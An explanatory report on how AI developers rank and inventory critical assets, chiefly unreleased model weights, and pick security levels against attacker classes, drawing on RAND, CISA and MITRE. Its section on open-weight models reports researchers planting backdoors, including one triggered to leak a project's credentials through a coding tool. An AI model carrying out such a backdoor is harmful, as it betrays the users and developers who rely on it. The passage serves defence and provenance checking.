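RAND (2024) chose to study weights partly because they concentrate so much of what goes into a model. Training GPT-4 would have taken a single graphics chip an estimated few thousand years, and reportedly used more than 10 terabytes of data. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without repeating that training. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At that price, a thief could generate a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, for less than $5,000.

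The theft is also irreversible. A company can change a stolen password or restart a cluster after a shutdown, but it cannot recall a file that others have copied.

RAND's other reason was that weights are easier to protect than most alternatives. People who use a model rarely need to read the whole file, so a developer can keep the weights behind an interface that returns answers but makes copying hard. The file's size also helps, because the invented company's 2 terabytes would take about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the transfer. Ease of protection is a good reason to start work on weights early, but it does not make them more critical.

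Other experts also give weights special attention. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere which projects would do most for AI security. Among the ten projects rated most important, hardware that protects weights, code and data while they are in use ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights alone ranked eighth. No other asset had its own project in the top ten. However, the participants rated projects, and an asset can be critical even if nobody has a promising project for protecting it. ARI calls weights a developer's most valuable assets, but it cites RAND for this, so the two sources are not independent.

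Outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, they ask the model many questions and use the answers to train an imitation. In April 2026, according to ARI, the White House science office described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill leading American models. Distillation requires access to the model's answers, so outsiders cannot easily use it on an unreleased model. The case for keeping weights secret is therefore strongest before a model is released.

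### Why protecting weights is not enough

When RAND researchers turned to algorithmic insights, they found an asset that does not sit in one file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort these techniques and pieces of design knowledge by the stage at which developers use them:

- Before and during training, insights include new model designs, better ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how a model will improve as it gets bigger or trains for longer. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is one example.
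- After the main training, they include methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model towards answers people prefer.
- When the model is in use, they include quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs more cheaply, and scaffolding, which is software that helps a model work through a task.

Their definition excludes weights, raw data and computing power. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a company has built it into a proprietary system.

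An insight can exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories at the same time. Even the most valuable insights can be small and simple. Participants in RAND's workshop thought someone could have leaked the central idea of the transformer in a casual conversation at a party. The researchers therefore concluded that companies might not be able to rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels".

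Someone who had stolen reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication could have used it to make every later model more helpful. The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates how good techniques can reduce the resources a developer needs, though RAND does not present it as a case of theft. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But DeepSeek still needed a lot of resources. Its figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

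A large developer has hundreds of small technical insights and cannot list them all as critical. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties that can help it choose among them. Two affect an insight's value to a thief: how well it transfers to other models, and how long it will stay useful before rivals discover or surpass it. The other four affect how easily it could leak: its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. Only the first two should determine whether an insight is critical, since one that will be obsolete in a month is not critical even if it is easy to steal.

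A code name and the responsible researcher's name are enough to identify a secret technique in the company's asset list. If the entry describes the technique, the list becomes another copy of the secret to protect.

The case for starting with weights still holds despite these findings. The researchers hold that a developer must adequately protect its weights in order to protect its insights, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. They also did not try to measure the harm from losing any particular insight, so their work cannot show that insights matter more than weights. A developer can reasonably rank its unreleased weights first and its most transferable, longest-lived insights just below them.

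### Models whose weights are public

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Protecting their own copies from theft then achieves nothing, and RAND excluded such models from its study. The integrity of the weights still matters, because anyone can alter a published model and offer the altered copy to others.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how little effort this takes. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a model from Alibaba. When the model was run through a coding tool and encountered a particular trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. In a model as large as the invented company's, changing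 that share would leave more than 999 billion weights untouched.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger. In joint guidance, Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise organisations to verify where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an unresolved risk. The UK government requires developers who follow its code of practice to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it will no longer match if someone alters the file.

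Publishing a model makes the developer's signing key and the page that lists the model's hashes more important, because an attacker who steals the key or takes over the page can make a tampered model look genuine. Unpublished assets, including the training data, the insights and any successor model still in training, keep their ratings. The developer needs to rank the model before publishing it, because it cannot withdraw the weights once others have them.

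### Two methods of ranking

The US government's FIPS 199 standard, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2004, asks federal agencies to rate the harm from losing confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. The harm is low if it would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The ratings form a security category:

category = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

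A computer system often holds several kinds of information. For each of the three types of loss, the system's rating is the highest given to any information it holds. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the system's overall rating is the highest of these three.

FIPS 199 illustrates the method with a power plant whose control system holds sensor readings and routine administrative records. The readings are not confidential, but their integrity and availability both rate high. The administrative records rate low on all three. The system takes the highest rating in each category, so it starts at low for confidentiality and high for the other two, which makes it a high-impact system. Averaging the ratings would have obscured the risk that someone could wreck the plant by falsifying the readings. The standard also allows a confidentiality rating of "not applicable" for public information, which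 would suit published weights.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a different method, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, for organisations that run power grids and other industrial systems. A team using it first decides how much harm the organisation could tolerate, then looks for events that would exceed that limit. It scores these events on criteria such as how long the damage would last, how far it would spread, what it would cost and whether people could be hurt. At this stage the team assumes that a capable attacker already has access, so nobody can dismiss an event by saying that the defences would prevent it.

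The team then works out which systems and information could produce the worst events, how an attacker would use them, and what engineers could change to make those events impossible or less harmful. An asset is critical if it has a part in an intolerable event. This gives a clear reason for every entry on the list, but an asset may be left off if nobody on the team thinks of the event it would be involved in.

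### Ranking the invented company's assets

Suppose the invented company scores five of its assets from 0 (no harm) to 3 (severe harm). It assumes for now that the office network holds nothing sensitive and can't be used to reach the other assets.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Training cluster | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
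| Training data | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Algorithmic insights | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Office network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the company adds the scores, insights rank below training data because only the secrecy of insights matters much. If it uses the highest score instead, insights, training data, the weights and the cluster all tie, so this method separates the office network from the other four assets but doesn't rank those four.

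Another problem with adding the scores is that they are only labels for low, medium and severe harm, so three minor losses count the same as one severe loss. If a score of 1 instead stood for $1 million of harm, 2 for $10 million and 3 for $100 million, the totals would be $201 million each for the weights and the cluster, $120 million for the data, $102 million for the insights and $3 million for the office network. The data would no longer tie with the weights, and its lead over the insights would shrink from 40% to 18%.

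Adding the scores works worst for an asset that scores high in only one category. If the company published its model weights, their confidentiality score would drop to 0, and so would their availability score, because copies would be everywhere. Their integrity score would stay at 3. Thousands of businesses might run the model, yet its total of 3 would rank it equal to the office network.

Neither method accounts for whether the company can undo the harm. The cluster scores 3 for availability and the weights score 3 for confidentiality, but the company can restart a cluster after most attacks, whereas it can never make stolen weights secret again. It could add a column for whether it could recover from each harm and how long that would take. It could never recover from the theft of weights or insights. Recovering from poisoned data might take the months needed to retrain the model, provided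 someone discovers the poisoning. If the company breaks ties by recovery time, and any remaining ties by the sum, the weights come first, the insights second, the data third and the cluster fourth.

Even this order depends on which events the company considers. ARI reports that Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and a physically destroyed cluster can't be restarted the next morning. Idaho's method handles this better because it scores events. Suppose the company's board decides that it could tolerate a loss of $500 million. If idle machinery costs $6 million a day, an outage would exceed that limit on the 84th day, while a software fault that stops training for a week would cost only $42 million. The company should then concentrate on whatever could stop the cluster for three months or more, such as the destruction of equipment that takes a long time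 to replace.

### Who should decide, and how to keep the list short

A researcher can judge what a training method would be worth to a rival far better than a security officer, but may have to work under the resulting restrictions. The company can therefore divide the work as Project Matrix did, with the researcher describing the consequences of a loss and a group from outside the team rating how critical the method is.

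That group needs people from research, security, operations and the legal department, and at least one member whose job is to consider harm to outsiders. A senior executive or the board should settle disputes and approve the limit of tolerable harm, since they control the budget and will have to answer for a serious loss. Under the UK code, the data custodian (the person or body that controls who may use the data) specifies security controls for the data, and developers should check that engineers have built them in.

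Outsiders may eventually make part of the decision. ARI wants two federal agencies to classify AI systems by how advanced they are, where people use them and how much harm they could do. RAND cautioned in 2024 that assessing large-scale risks to society was still a young field, and suggested that developers might protect potentially risky models by default until someone had assessed them. A company could make this a standing rule and treat every new model as critical until the group decides otherwise.

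A default like this makes the list longer, and lists tend to grow anyway. People might get into trouble for leaving out an asset that an attacker later steals, but not for adding an unimportant one. Old entries stay because removing them takes effort and someone's approval. The federal database, for example, grew to 77,000 assets.

The highest-impact rule adds to the problem, because an asset needs only one severe score to reach the top grade. Suppose each asset has a 30% chance of scoring 3 for any one type of loss, and the three scores are independent. The share of assets with at least one 3 is then

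1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Two-thirds of the company's assets would get the top rating, although fewer than a third score as severe on any given measure. Systems that store many kinds of information are even more prone to high ratings. If each kind has a 10% chance of a high rating, a system that holds ten kinds has a 65% chance of getting one. Engineers can limit this effect by moving the sensitive material to a separate system.

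The company can avoid much of the trouble by keeping two lists. The first is the full inventory that the UK code requires, which can be as long as necessary. The second is the critical list, which should have a fixed number of places, perhaps ten at first, so that anyone who proposes an eleventh asset has to say which of the ten matters less. Each entry on the critical list should include the event that makes the asset critical and expire after six months unless the asset's owner renews it. If the group cannot agree on which asset to drop, it can ask the board for an eleventh place and for the money and staff to protect the additional asset.

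## Finding every copy and every dependency

A company's list of critical assets may contain only ten names, such as "unreleased weights" or "training data". To protect these assets, the company has to turn the list into an inventory that records where each asset is, who can reach it and what it needs to work. The inventory has to include every copy of an asset because a thief needs to steal only one of them.

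The *CRR Supplemental Resource Guide* (2016), which Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Department of Homeland Security, lists what an inventory entry usually contains. The table below adapts those fields to the invented company's weights and adds some for files that are easy to copy.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Asset and form | Final checkpoint of the unreleased model, as full-precision files, with their hash |
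| Owner | Head of model training |
| Custodian | Storage team |
| Location | Weight store, main data centre |
| Copies and backups | A link to a separate entry for each |
| Where the company processes and sends it | Evaluation machines, serving machines, two partners |
| Who and what can read it | Named staff and programs |
| Who and what can change it | The training program and two administrators |
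| What it depends on | Storage system, identity provider, encryption keys |
| What depends on it | The product launch |
| Last checked | Date, and how |

The owner has primary responsibility for the asset, and the custodian looks after it on the owner's behalf. Carnegie Mellon's guide allows a department to be the owner, but a named person is better for weights, because somebody has to answer when an auditor asks why a copy still exists. The guide also says that a data custodian should always know exactly who has access, and that internal auditors or an independent organisation should review that access periodically. The review should include programs as well as people. If a backup program reads the weight store every night, an attacker who takes over the program's account can read the weights too.

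Industrial companies need similar records for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. An AI developer has some of these computers in its data centres' cooling and power systems. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written by nine agencies from six countries, recommends five steps: set the scope, identify the assets and record their attributes, sort them into categories, keep the data in a secure central database, and update it throughout each asset's life. Staff should inspect sites in person as well as survey the network, and should record every device they add or remove, even in an emergency. The guidance tells operators to complete these steps first, then compare the inventory with databases of known flaws.

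The guidance gives 14 fields high priority, including criticality, physical location and user accounts, but gives the owner only medium priority. Medium priority may be enough for a pump controller that stays in one place for years, but an engineer can copy a set of weights in an afternoon, and if the copy has no owner, nobody will decide when to delete it.

### The life of a set of weights

The company first has to decide what counts as a copy. A sensible definition is one complete set of weights in any format, whether in a single file or spread across several machines. Many copies will be spread out because a large model does not fit on one accelerator. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, the invented company needs at least 11 to hold its 2-terabyte model.

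Copies begin to accumulate during training, when the cluster saves a checkpoint every few hours or days. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) describe weights at this stage as constantly changing and confined to a few tightly managed clusters, though this is their account of normal practice and isn't based on a survey of developers. In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the highest level of AI security, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. She gave no figures, but expected developers to move weights increasingly into data centres. A researcher might copy a checkpoint to a convenient machine to find out why a training run went wrong, then forget about the file once the problem is solved. RAND advises developers to store weights on secure servers and never on local devices.

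Evaluating a model produces more copies of it, often on separate machines with different administrators. Testers may also receive a version without safety training so they can see the worst the model could do. Some thieves would prefer that version to the finished product, so it needs its own entry in the inventory.

Next, engineers compress the model by quantisation. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two shrinks the invented company's model from 2 terabytes to 1 terabyte, and using half a byte shrinks it to 500 gigabytes. A search for 2-terabyte models would miss both compressed copies. A compressed model can keep most of the original's ability, so the company should give it the same rating as the original unless tests show it is much less useful.

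Serving, in which machines load the model to answer requests, usually creates the most copies. Jain and colleagues explain that developers copy a finished checkpoint onto many accelerators, often in other companies' data centres, where it stays in memory for long periods. The cloud company controls the hardware there while the developer controls the software, so the inventory needs to record who operates the machines as well as who uses them. Serving machines may also keep the weight files on their own disks, where they can remain after the developer moves its work elsewhere.

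RAND recommends regular backups in secure locations, which the company can easily list. Automatic backups are harder to track. Many storage systems take periodic snapshots of everything they hold, including any folder where a researcher has left a checkpoint. If the researcher later deletes the folder, the snapshot still contains the weights.

Finally, some copies leave the company. Most outside testers can work through an interface, but a cloud partner that hosts the model, or a laboratory that studies its internal workings, may need the weights themselves. Because the developer can't search a partner's network for leftover files, its contract should require a list of the machines and accounts that can reach the weights, a deletion date, and written confirmation that the partner has deleted every copy, including backups.

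### Mapping what each asset depends on

A list of valuable assets would omit some of the systems that control access to weights, such as the identity provider and the job scheduler, because they hold nothing a rival would pay for. An identity provider checks who a user is and confirms that identity to other systems, so an attacker who controls it can pose as an engineer with access to the weights. A job scheduler decides which machines in a cluster run which programs, so an attacker who controls it may be able to run a program on a machine that has already loaded the weights.

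Crown jewels analysis is a method for finding assets like these. It comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) describes four layers. Analysts start with the organisation's objectives, then list the tasks that achieve each objective, the system functions that each task needs, and the assets that provide each function. The table traces two such chains for the invented company.

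| Layer | Training | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Finish the next model on time | Keep the weights from outsiders |
| Task | Run programs across the cluster | Check every request to read the weights |
| Function | Assign programs to machines | Confirm who is asking |
| Asset | Job scheduler | Identity provider |

Analysts read such a map downwards to find dependencies and upwards to find the impact of a failure (MITRE, 2021). A full map has many branches, and one asset can support several of them. Experts inside the organisation judge how badly the loss of each item would affect the item above it, using four levels: total failure, significant degradation, partial loss that staff can work around, and little or no loss. Software can then simulate the failure of one or more assets and show which objectives would be affected.

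The company should list secrecy as a separate objective. Kertzner and colleagues' example objectives concern services such as uninterrupted power, cooling and fire suppression. If an AI developer listed only training and serving as objectives, its map would show what could stop work but could easily miss what could expose the weights.

For the same reason, analysts should rate an outage separately from a takeover. If the invented company's identity provider stopped working for a day, staff could not log in, but training jobs already running might continue, so the experts might rate the outage as significant degradation. If an attacker took over the identity provider, the secrecy objective could fail completely. The identity provider would then belong on the ten-item critical list, and the scheduler might too.

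Kertzner and colleagues found that knowledge of crown jewels is often spread across many roles, and that in many cases no individual or organisation fully understands what depends on an asset. They recommend interviewing managers, operators, engineers and technicians as well as security staff. The invented company could interview its researchers first, then the engineers responsible for each system the researchers name, and continue until it has traced its dependencies down to its suppliers and power supply.

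According to MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis*, the process can detect dependencies too subtle for less rigorous methods. MITRE is assessing its own method, however, and Kertzner and colleagues, who mention its use at an oil refinery, do not compare its results with those of any other approach. Some independent evidence supports looking beyond obvious valuables. People from the oil and gas industry helped CISA draw up a sample list of assets for the 2025 guidance, which included identity and access management and the software that coordinates other programs. The exercise was virtual and involved no site visits, so the list shows what experts thought to include rather than what a search would find.

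Tracing dependencies accounted for most of the expected cost of Project Matrix, so a developer should probably begin with one asset. The developer's model weights are the natural choice, because many of the systems that protect them will also appear in the dependency maps for the other critical assets.

### Tools for finding copies, and what they miss

Automated discovery tools search a network for connected devices, either by trying to contact every possible address or by monitoring traffic for unfamiliar machines. They can find a forgotten server but may not detect that it holds a checkpoint, so the company also has to search the storage on the machines it finds.

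A model registry records each version of a company's models, where it is stored and how engineers produced it. RAND recommends a central inventory for models in production, with controls on who can use it. The company should extend this to checkpoints and experimental versions, which may be just as valuable to a thief. The training software should register each checkpoint automatically, because busy researchers will forget. Even then, the registry will not contain copies made outside the approved software.

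Cryptographic hashes can help a company find copies of its model weights. The company can calculate the hash of each weight file and search its storage for other files with the same hash, whatever their names. This search will miss a copy that somebody has compressed, encrypted or split into different pieces, because any change to a file changes its hash. The company can also record a new hash whenever its own software converts a model, and look for unusually large files whose hashes it has not recorded.

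RAND recommends checking the integrity of weights with both hashes and digital signatures, which developers make with their signing keys. Neither method keeps the weights secret, and a stolen copy will still have a valid signature.

A bill of materials for AI is a list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, any earlier model it started from, the training code and outside software libraries. Each item should have a version number and, where possible, a hash. This lets the company trace a poisoned dataset to every model that used it. The list is only as complete as the information that engineers and suppliers provide, and a supplier may refuse to disclose its training data. The list also doesn't show where copies of the model are stored, so the company still needs a registry. It wouldn't normally include the identity provider either, which helps control access to the model but isn't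 part of it.

### How often to look

US federal agencies have to search for devices and for flaws on different schedules. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* (2022) ordered civilian agencies to meet the following requirements by 3 April 2023:

| Activity | Interval |
|---|---|
| Automated discovery of devices on the network | Every 7 days |
| Start of a search for vulnerabilities on all discovered devices | Every 14 days |
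| Update of the signatures used to detect flaws | Within 24 hours of the vendor's release |

Agencies can run discovery more often because it is simpler. It usually requires no special access, whereas a thorough search for vulnerabilities needs an account that can inspect each machine's software and settings. That search may take more than 14 days in a large agency, so the directive requires agencies to start a new one every 14 days even if the last has not finished. Any device that discovery misses will also be missed by the search for vulnerabilities, which is a practical reason to look for assets first, although agencies run both searches continually.

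An AI developer that copied these rules exactly would leave large gaps. The directive excludes containers, which are software packages that may run for only minutes, and online services that other companies manage, and developers often use both. CISA's *BOD 23-01* implementation guidance adds that the directive does not require an inventory of software or configurations. It also warns that agencies incorrectly describe many networks as air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from all others, so a developer should check any such claim about the network that holds its weights.

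The seven-day interval is also too long, because at one gigabit per second somebody could send the invented company's weights to another machine 37 times in a week. Periodic searches help find forgotten copies, but to catch new ones the company needs to record every large read from the weight store and, as a later safeguard, limit outgoing data.

The inventory should also include the scanning tools. According to CISA's guidance, attackers commonly target accounts with elevated privileges, including those that agencies use to look for vulnerabilities. If a company gives its scanner an account that can read every file on every server, an attacker who takes over that account can read the model weights.

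In June 2026 CISA issued another directive, BOD 26-04. It requires agencies to continuously identify and tag all the assets they own that outsiders can reach over the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Executive Gov reports that the new directive revoked two older ones. CISA's notice (2026) lists BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 as the directives that BOD 26-04 improves on, so the intervals in BOD 23-01 apparently still apply.

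### Counting copies, environments and accounts

Suppose the invented company completes its inventory shortly before launching its model. It finds 200 checkpoints, 400 serving copies, 6 evaluation copies, 3 backups and 2 copies with partners, for a total of 611. That total is a poor measure of how easily somebody could steal the model, even if it sounds alarming.

The company can learn more by counting environments and accounts. An environment here means a group of machines that share administrators and network defences, so an attacker who controls the group can probably read everything in it. The figures below assume that no account appears in more than one row.

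| | Copies | Environments | Accounts that can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | 200 | 1 | 60 |
| Serving | 400 | 4 | 20 |
| Evaluation | 6 | 3 | 90 |
| Backups | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Partners | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Identity provider and job scheduler | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 611 | 14 | 240 |

Evaluation and partners together have 8 of the 611 copies but 140 of the 240 accounts. The last row has no copies, but its 15 administrators can give themselves access to the copies in the other rows. An inventory that listed only files would omit these administrators.

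Suppose each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of giving the weights to an outsider, because an attacker takes it over or its user misuses it. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one account does so is

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

Doubling the company's serving copies to 800 would not change this figure if they stayed in the same four environments, with the same 20 accounts. Sending a single copy to a new partner with 50 accounts would raise the figure to about 25%.

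The calculation is crude because accounts are not equally risky, and one deception or software flaw could expose many of them at once. The number of environments therefore matters too. Each has its own administrators and its own settings to get right, and an attacker can choose the weakest. The number of copies also matters for some kinds of theft, since more machines mean more disks that somebody could steal or fail to wipe, and more hardware that a cloud company's staff can reach.

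Deleting copies is usually the cheapest way to reduce exposure, but some deletions reduce it far more than others. If the company deleted 190 old checkpoints, it would have 31% fewer copies, but the same 60 accounts could still read the remaining ten. If it deleted four evaluation copies after the tests ended, however, it could then close two environments and 70 accounts. This would lower the estimated chance of theft from 21% to about 16%, even though the company had removed less than 1% of its copies.

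This might take an engineer a day, or $1,600 at the earlier rate of $200 an hour. Keeping the two environments secure would mean paying for monitoring, repairs and access reviews for as long as they existed. Deleting the checkpoints is also worthwhile because it frees 380 terabytes of storage and leaves fewer files to track.

The company should keep some copies that it could delete. It needs backups in case of sabotage, and may need older checkpoints to find out when someone tampered with a model. Carnegie Mellon's guide warns that keeping too little information can also break the law. A simple rule would be to keep the latest ten checkpoints and a few milestones, and to give every other copy an expiry date when creating it. If the company encrypts each copy with a separate key, it can make a copy unreadable by destroying its key, even if snapshots of the copy survive.

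### Signs of a failing inventory

An entry without an owner is the easiest problem to spot. Often the owner has left the company or moved to another team. The company should find a new owner or delete the copy. A large number of ownerless entries suggests that people are creating copies faster than anyone is reviewing them.

A missing date is nearly as bad, because nobody can tell whether the entry describes the company as it is now or as it was two models ago. The date should show when somebody last confirmed that the copy existed and checked who could read it. Editing the entry's description should not reset the date. In its directive, CISA asks agencies to track how often they list their assets and how much of their network each search covers, and a developer could report the same two figures to its board.

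The most serious sign is a mismatch between the inventory and the company's logs. Storage logs can show which accounts read the weights, and network logs can show where large amounts of data went. If the logs point to 613 complete copies and the inventory lists 611, the company needs to find the two unlisted copies. An intruder may take the weights in small pieces over several weeks, so the company should add up each account's reads over time as well as look for large transfers. It should also check the logs for listed copies that nobody uses. If no account has opened an evaluation copy for six months, its owner should explain why the company still needs it.

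## Choosing how well to protect weights, research knowledge and data

Once a company has an inventory, it knows where its critical assets are and who can reach them. It then has to decide how capable an attacker each asset should withstand, based on how much harm the loss would do and who would want to cause it. The company can make this decision without a list of flaws. When assessors find flaws later, the company can compare them with this target to see how far its protection falls short.

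Without a target level of protection, a security team cannot tell when it has done enough. It might fix every flaw its scanning software reports and still leave the weights where one bribed administrator could copy them. If the company has already decided that its weights must be protected against bribery, that administrator's access is a serious gap, even though no scanner will report it.

One way to judge who might attack is to compare the cost of stealing an asset with the cost of making it. If the invented company trains its model for 100 days at $6 million a day, the computing costs $600 million. In its 2024 study of model weights, RAND assumes a budget of up to $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state-sponsored hacking group, which is less than 2% of that cost. Theft would cost a state less than training even if it took dozens of attempts. The real gap is probably wider,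 because state agencies reuse tools they have already paid for. The comparison leaves out attackers who want to do harm rather than save money, so the company has to consider them separately.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines five operational capacities by the people, time and money behind an attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same definitions for algorithmic insights.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
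|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
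| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

Each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. The two highest also have advantages beyond their budgets, such as legal protection from their own government and the ability to intercept communications. Real attackers do not always fit a class exactly. For example, a rich criminal gang might have the money of OC4 without the state's help. RAND therefore advises companies to choose the closest class and adjust their defences for the differences.

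OC3 includes attackers as different as a gang of ten hackers and a senior researcher with no hacking skills. An insider will also usually have far less than $1 million to spend. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment. A company that aims to withstand OC3 needs measures against both.

OC4 and OC5 operations differ partly in frequency. The leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations (OC4) a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones (OC5). A company choosing between the two highest levels of protection therefore has to judge whether its model would be among the few things a powerful state wants most.

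### How RAND derived the security levels

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are the protection a system needs against OC1 to OC5 respectively. To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack routes in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
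- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The researchers included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. They also included a few routes whose evidence was not public, if several experts vouched for them, and some newer routes that most of the experts who commented considered likely.

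Experts then rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. If a route scored above 1 for a class, RAND generally assigned the defence against it to the matching security level. For instance, eight routes were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company aiming for SL3 can leave out defences needed only against those eight. The researchers adjusted the results through further rounds of consultation, partly to add backup defences.

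The evidence that these attacks happen is stronger than the evidence for the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and each published score is a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but differed widely on physical intrusion, suppliers, spying and what the most capable states can do.

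Experts broadly agreed on security levels SL1 and SL2, and disagreed moderately about the details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the measures in SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects its scores are too low, because government specialists said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

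The scores also describe a single operation. If an attack has a 2% chance of success and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

A developer that expects many attempts may therefore need more protection than the class of any one attacker suggests.

### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 has everything that SL1 and SL2 require. The table lists a few measures that RAND adds at each level.

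| Level | Measures added | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs | No set number |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | No set number |
| SL3 | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights during use | 4 |
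| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

RAND makes a weaker claim about SL5, its highest security level. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers or most of their operations, but a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024, RAND believed that nobody could reach SL5 yet because some of the necessary technology did not exist.

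The step from SL2 to SL3 is important because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. In the invented company, 240 accounts can read the weights or grant access to them. If the company cut this number to 30, and each account still had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being used to give the weights to an outsider, the yearly chance of a theft would fall from 21% to 3%. An interface that lets researchers run experiments on a model but not read its weights can achieve part of this reduction without excluding anyone.

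A company can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another. Excellent software security won't stop a guard from taking bribes. Strong protection in one place also can't make up for weak protection in another. RAND's benchmarks cover training, research, internal use, public services and copies that other organisations run. If the invented company protects its training cluster to SL4 but gives the same weights to a partner at SL2, a thief only needs to get past the partner's SL2 protections.

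### Detailed controls for SL3 and SL5

The 2024 study offered its lists of measures as a guide rather than a standard. Two publications from 2026 have made the levels more concrete. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. A company should be able to introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months.

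Under the main measures in the 2024 version of SL3, a company keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it uses for nothing else. Authorised staff reach them only through a simple, well-tested program, and sensitive operations require more than one person's approval. Software monitors for unusual behaviour, and people also review sensitive operations. An outside team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code tries to break in, and some of its tests start from an insider's position. None of this requires new technology, so the estimate of six to 12 months is plausible for a company that already has good basic security, though the estimate is RAND's own.

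SL5 is a much longer project. Thiergart's task force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the requirements that companies must plan years ahead. The online edition, which the task force updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. That is fewer than RAND's 262 because the draft leaves out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would also need.

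The plan starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read the protected weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software that the company has tested and signed, so an engineer cannot log in and try out new code there. Researchers, and AI models doing research, run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large to send at that speed has to travel on encrypted drives.

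The other controls concern buildings, people and equipment:

- The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against leaking radio signals and interlocking doors at every entrance.
- Staff fall into five grades according to what they can reach. Only those in the top grade may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.
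- AI chips must encrypt the data that passes between them, resist tampering and keep other parts of the computer out of their memory. Companies need to approach chip makers early, because such features take years to develop.
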